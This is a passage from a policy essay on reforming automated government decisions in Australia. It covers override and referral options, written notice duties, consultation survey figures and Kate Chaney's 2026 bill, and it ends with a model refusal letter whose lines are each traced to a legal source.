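The department considered two ways for officials to correct results without waiting for an appeal. The first would refer a case to a human when the information didn't fit the program's rules. The second, for sensitive decisions, might allow the program only to approve, with every possible refusal going to an official. Finland's customs service has a similar rule for review requests.

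The department argued that if the law leaves no discretion, referral wouldn't change the outcome and would only add cost and delay. This is true when the facts are right. The law gave nobody any discretion over Dana's insurance payment, but an official who asked what the $900 was for would still have reached a different result. Robodebt also concerned debts that followed from fixed rules.

The second way would let officials substitute their own decision for the program's. The department described three possible tests:

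- An official could replace an incorrect decision with the correct one. This suits rules with only one right answer.
- An official could replace an undesirable decision with the correct or preferable one. This suits decisions that involve discretion.
- An official could make a replacement only for certain outcomes, such as one that favours the person.

Aged care officials have a power like the first, but it probably wouldn't help Joan, because her level was set according to the rules, whereas the second test would help her. The third would protect people from losing money as a result of drawing attention to their case, although the department worried that computer errors could give some people windfalls.

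Most existing laws do not require an official to act on an error. The department suggested a duty to at least consider replacing the decision, and noted that the laws differ on whether the new decision applies from the original date. It thought people who had relied on a wrong decision might need protection. Some laws already waive an overpayment if the person received the money in good faith and repayment would cause severe hardship. The department also mentioned an older recommendation that officials consult a senior colleague before overriding a system. Michigan's consultants had wanted a similar check.

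### Options for telling people

The department recognised that publishing information on a website isn't enough, because people rarely look for it there. It suggested giving each affected person a written notice, either with the decision or earlier, for instance through a declaration that applicants complete before they start. The notice should be clear, short and accessible.

Its main concern was that agencies would send so many notices about minor decisions that people would stop reading them. That is a real risk, but one more sentence in a letter the agency is already sending adds very little to read. The department also considered an exception for rules that take effect automatically, without any "decision". A broad exception of that kind would leave the same gap as the ICO's draft definition of a decision.

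The department worried that giving reasons in the original letter would duplicate existing rights. People who can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, or who have rights under the 1977 judicial review act, can already request a statement of reasons. But they have to know that they can, and that there is something worth asking about. Including reasons in the original letter would remove the need to ask and might prevent some appeals.

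From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decisions they make that significantly affect people, and the kinds of personal information they use in them. The duty is overdue, since the privacy regulator found that only four of 23 agencies disclosed their use of automation. It will help journalists, researchers and advisers, but someone who has just received a refusal is unlikely to open a privacy policy, and would not learn from it whether a computer decided her case. The government had also agreed to give people a right to ask for meaningful information about these automated decisions, but left it for a later round of reform.

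### What the consultation heard

The consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a summary published that August, reports 41 submissions, 20 survey responses, eight roundtables and three smaller discussions.

| Survey question | Answers from 20 people |
|---|---|
| Being able to ask for a review | 90% very important |
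| A human being able to fix an error | 85% very important |
| Learning about the automation together with the decision | 80% very important |
| An explanation of why the system made the decision | 80% very important |
| Rules for computers compared with rules for humans | 50% stricter, 40% the same, none looser |
| Rules across agencies | 55% adaptable, 35% the same for all |

The figures come from 20 people who chose to respond, so each answer accounts for five percentage points. No respondent thought review was unimportant. The last row shows that a majority wanted agencies to be able to adapt the rules, although the project aimed for a consistent framework. Both are possible if the law sets a minimum that agencies may only add to.

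People who made submissions or joined the discussions wanted notices to state how far an agency had used automation. They asked for clear explanations and for human intervention at several stages, including to replace incorrect decisions. They thought exemptions should be exceptional, for purposes such as national security, law enforcement or protecting people from harm. They also wanted agencies to tell people how to complain and how to seek internal or external review.

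The department didn't attribute these views to anyone, set out the arguments on each side, or report which of the three review options people preferred. The strongest objections on record are therefore the department's own, about cost, delay, notice fatigue, and fraudsters who might learn the rules and adjust their claims to fit.

### Bills before a framework

The government committed itself to a framework in July 2026. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would apply across the whole government. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an announcement on her website, it has three main parts:

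- Agencies would have to be open about where they use automated decisions.
- Human oversight and the power to override would be mandatory for high-risk decisions.
- People would have a "fast, genuine right to review".

Chaney based the bill on a policy paper she published in March after consulting legal experts, advocates and more than 760 constituents. Over 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. They came from her electorate, so the figure may not hold nationally. A bill from a single MP has little chance of passing unless the government supports it, but it gives parliament a text to compare with whatever the government produces.

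Chaney's proposal for overrides is similar to Canada's level III, except that under level III a human makes every final decision. A right to override takes less staff time, because the program can finish most cases, but someone has to notice the bad result. She used aged care to argue for a general rule, pointing out that the government's planned fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results in that one program. Her bill would help people in Joan's position more than that fix would, if it treats aged care decisions as high-risk and lets officials depart from the rules.

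The 2026 disability insurance bill would widen automation to include "evaluative determinations". The Attorney-General's Department had treated discretionary decisions as higher risk, for which referral to a human and review rights might have to be mandatory. If parliament passes the bill before the general framework, people could face automated judgements about their needs without those safeguards. Reviewers would also need the wider power to substitute their own decision, because a judgement about someone's needs often has more than one lawful answer.

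### A model decision notice

The rules from different countries fit together reasonably well in a single letter. This one is for Dana.

> We have refused your housing supplement for March. A computer program made this decision, and no official has looked at your case. The income limit is $1,500. Using figures from your bank, the program counted $1,200 from your employer and $900 from an insurer, a total of $2,100. Compensation for a loss does not count, and without the $900 you would be under the limit. We can also pay people over the limit if a refusal would be unreasonable, but only an official can decide that. You can ask an official for a new decision, free of charge, by calling, writing or visiting us within a month of getting this letter. The official will not rely on the program's result and can replace it. If you still disagree, or hear nothing for 56 days, you can appeal to the independent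 tribunal. If you are late for a good reason, you can still ask. Our website explains how the program works.

| Line | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | Australia's aged-care law, which requires a notice to state the result and when it applies |
| 2 | French and Finnish law, and the Australian department's suggestion of a written notice |
| 3 | The information French agencies must give on request, and Canada's draft rule on the main factors behind a refusal |
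| 4 | The EU court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company could say how different data would change the result |
| 5 | Finland's rule that cases needing judgement go to a person |
| 6 | Finland's free review, and Britain's former right to ask within a month for a new decision with a human involved |
| 7 | The French constitutional court's condition for automated decisions |
| 8 | Scotland's 56-day limit, after which a claimant can go to the tribunal |
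| 9 | Michigan's rule on late appeals for good cause, which the agency's notices did not mention |
| 10 | Recommendation 17.1 |

If the letter demanded repayment of a debt, it would need another line saying that the agency won't collect the money during a dispute, as Holmes recommended after Robodebt. Line 3 is easy to produce because the program already has the figures. Line 4 is harder because the program would have to test which deposit changed the decision, and with a model that learned its own rules, the answer could be much less clear.

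Line 4 should also trouble the agency. If its software can identify that one unexplained deposit decided the case, the agency could have asked Dana about the deposit before refusing her.
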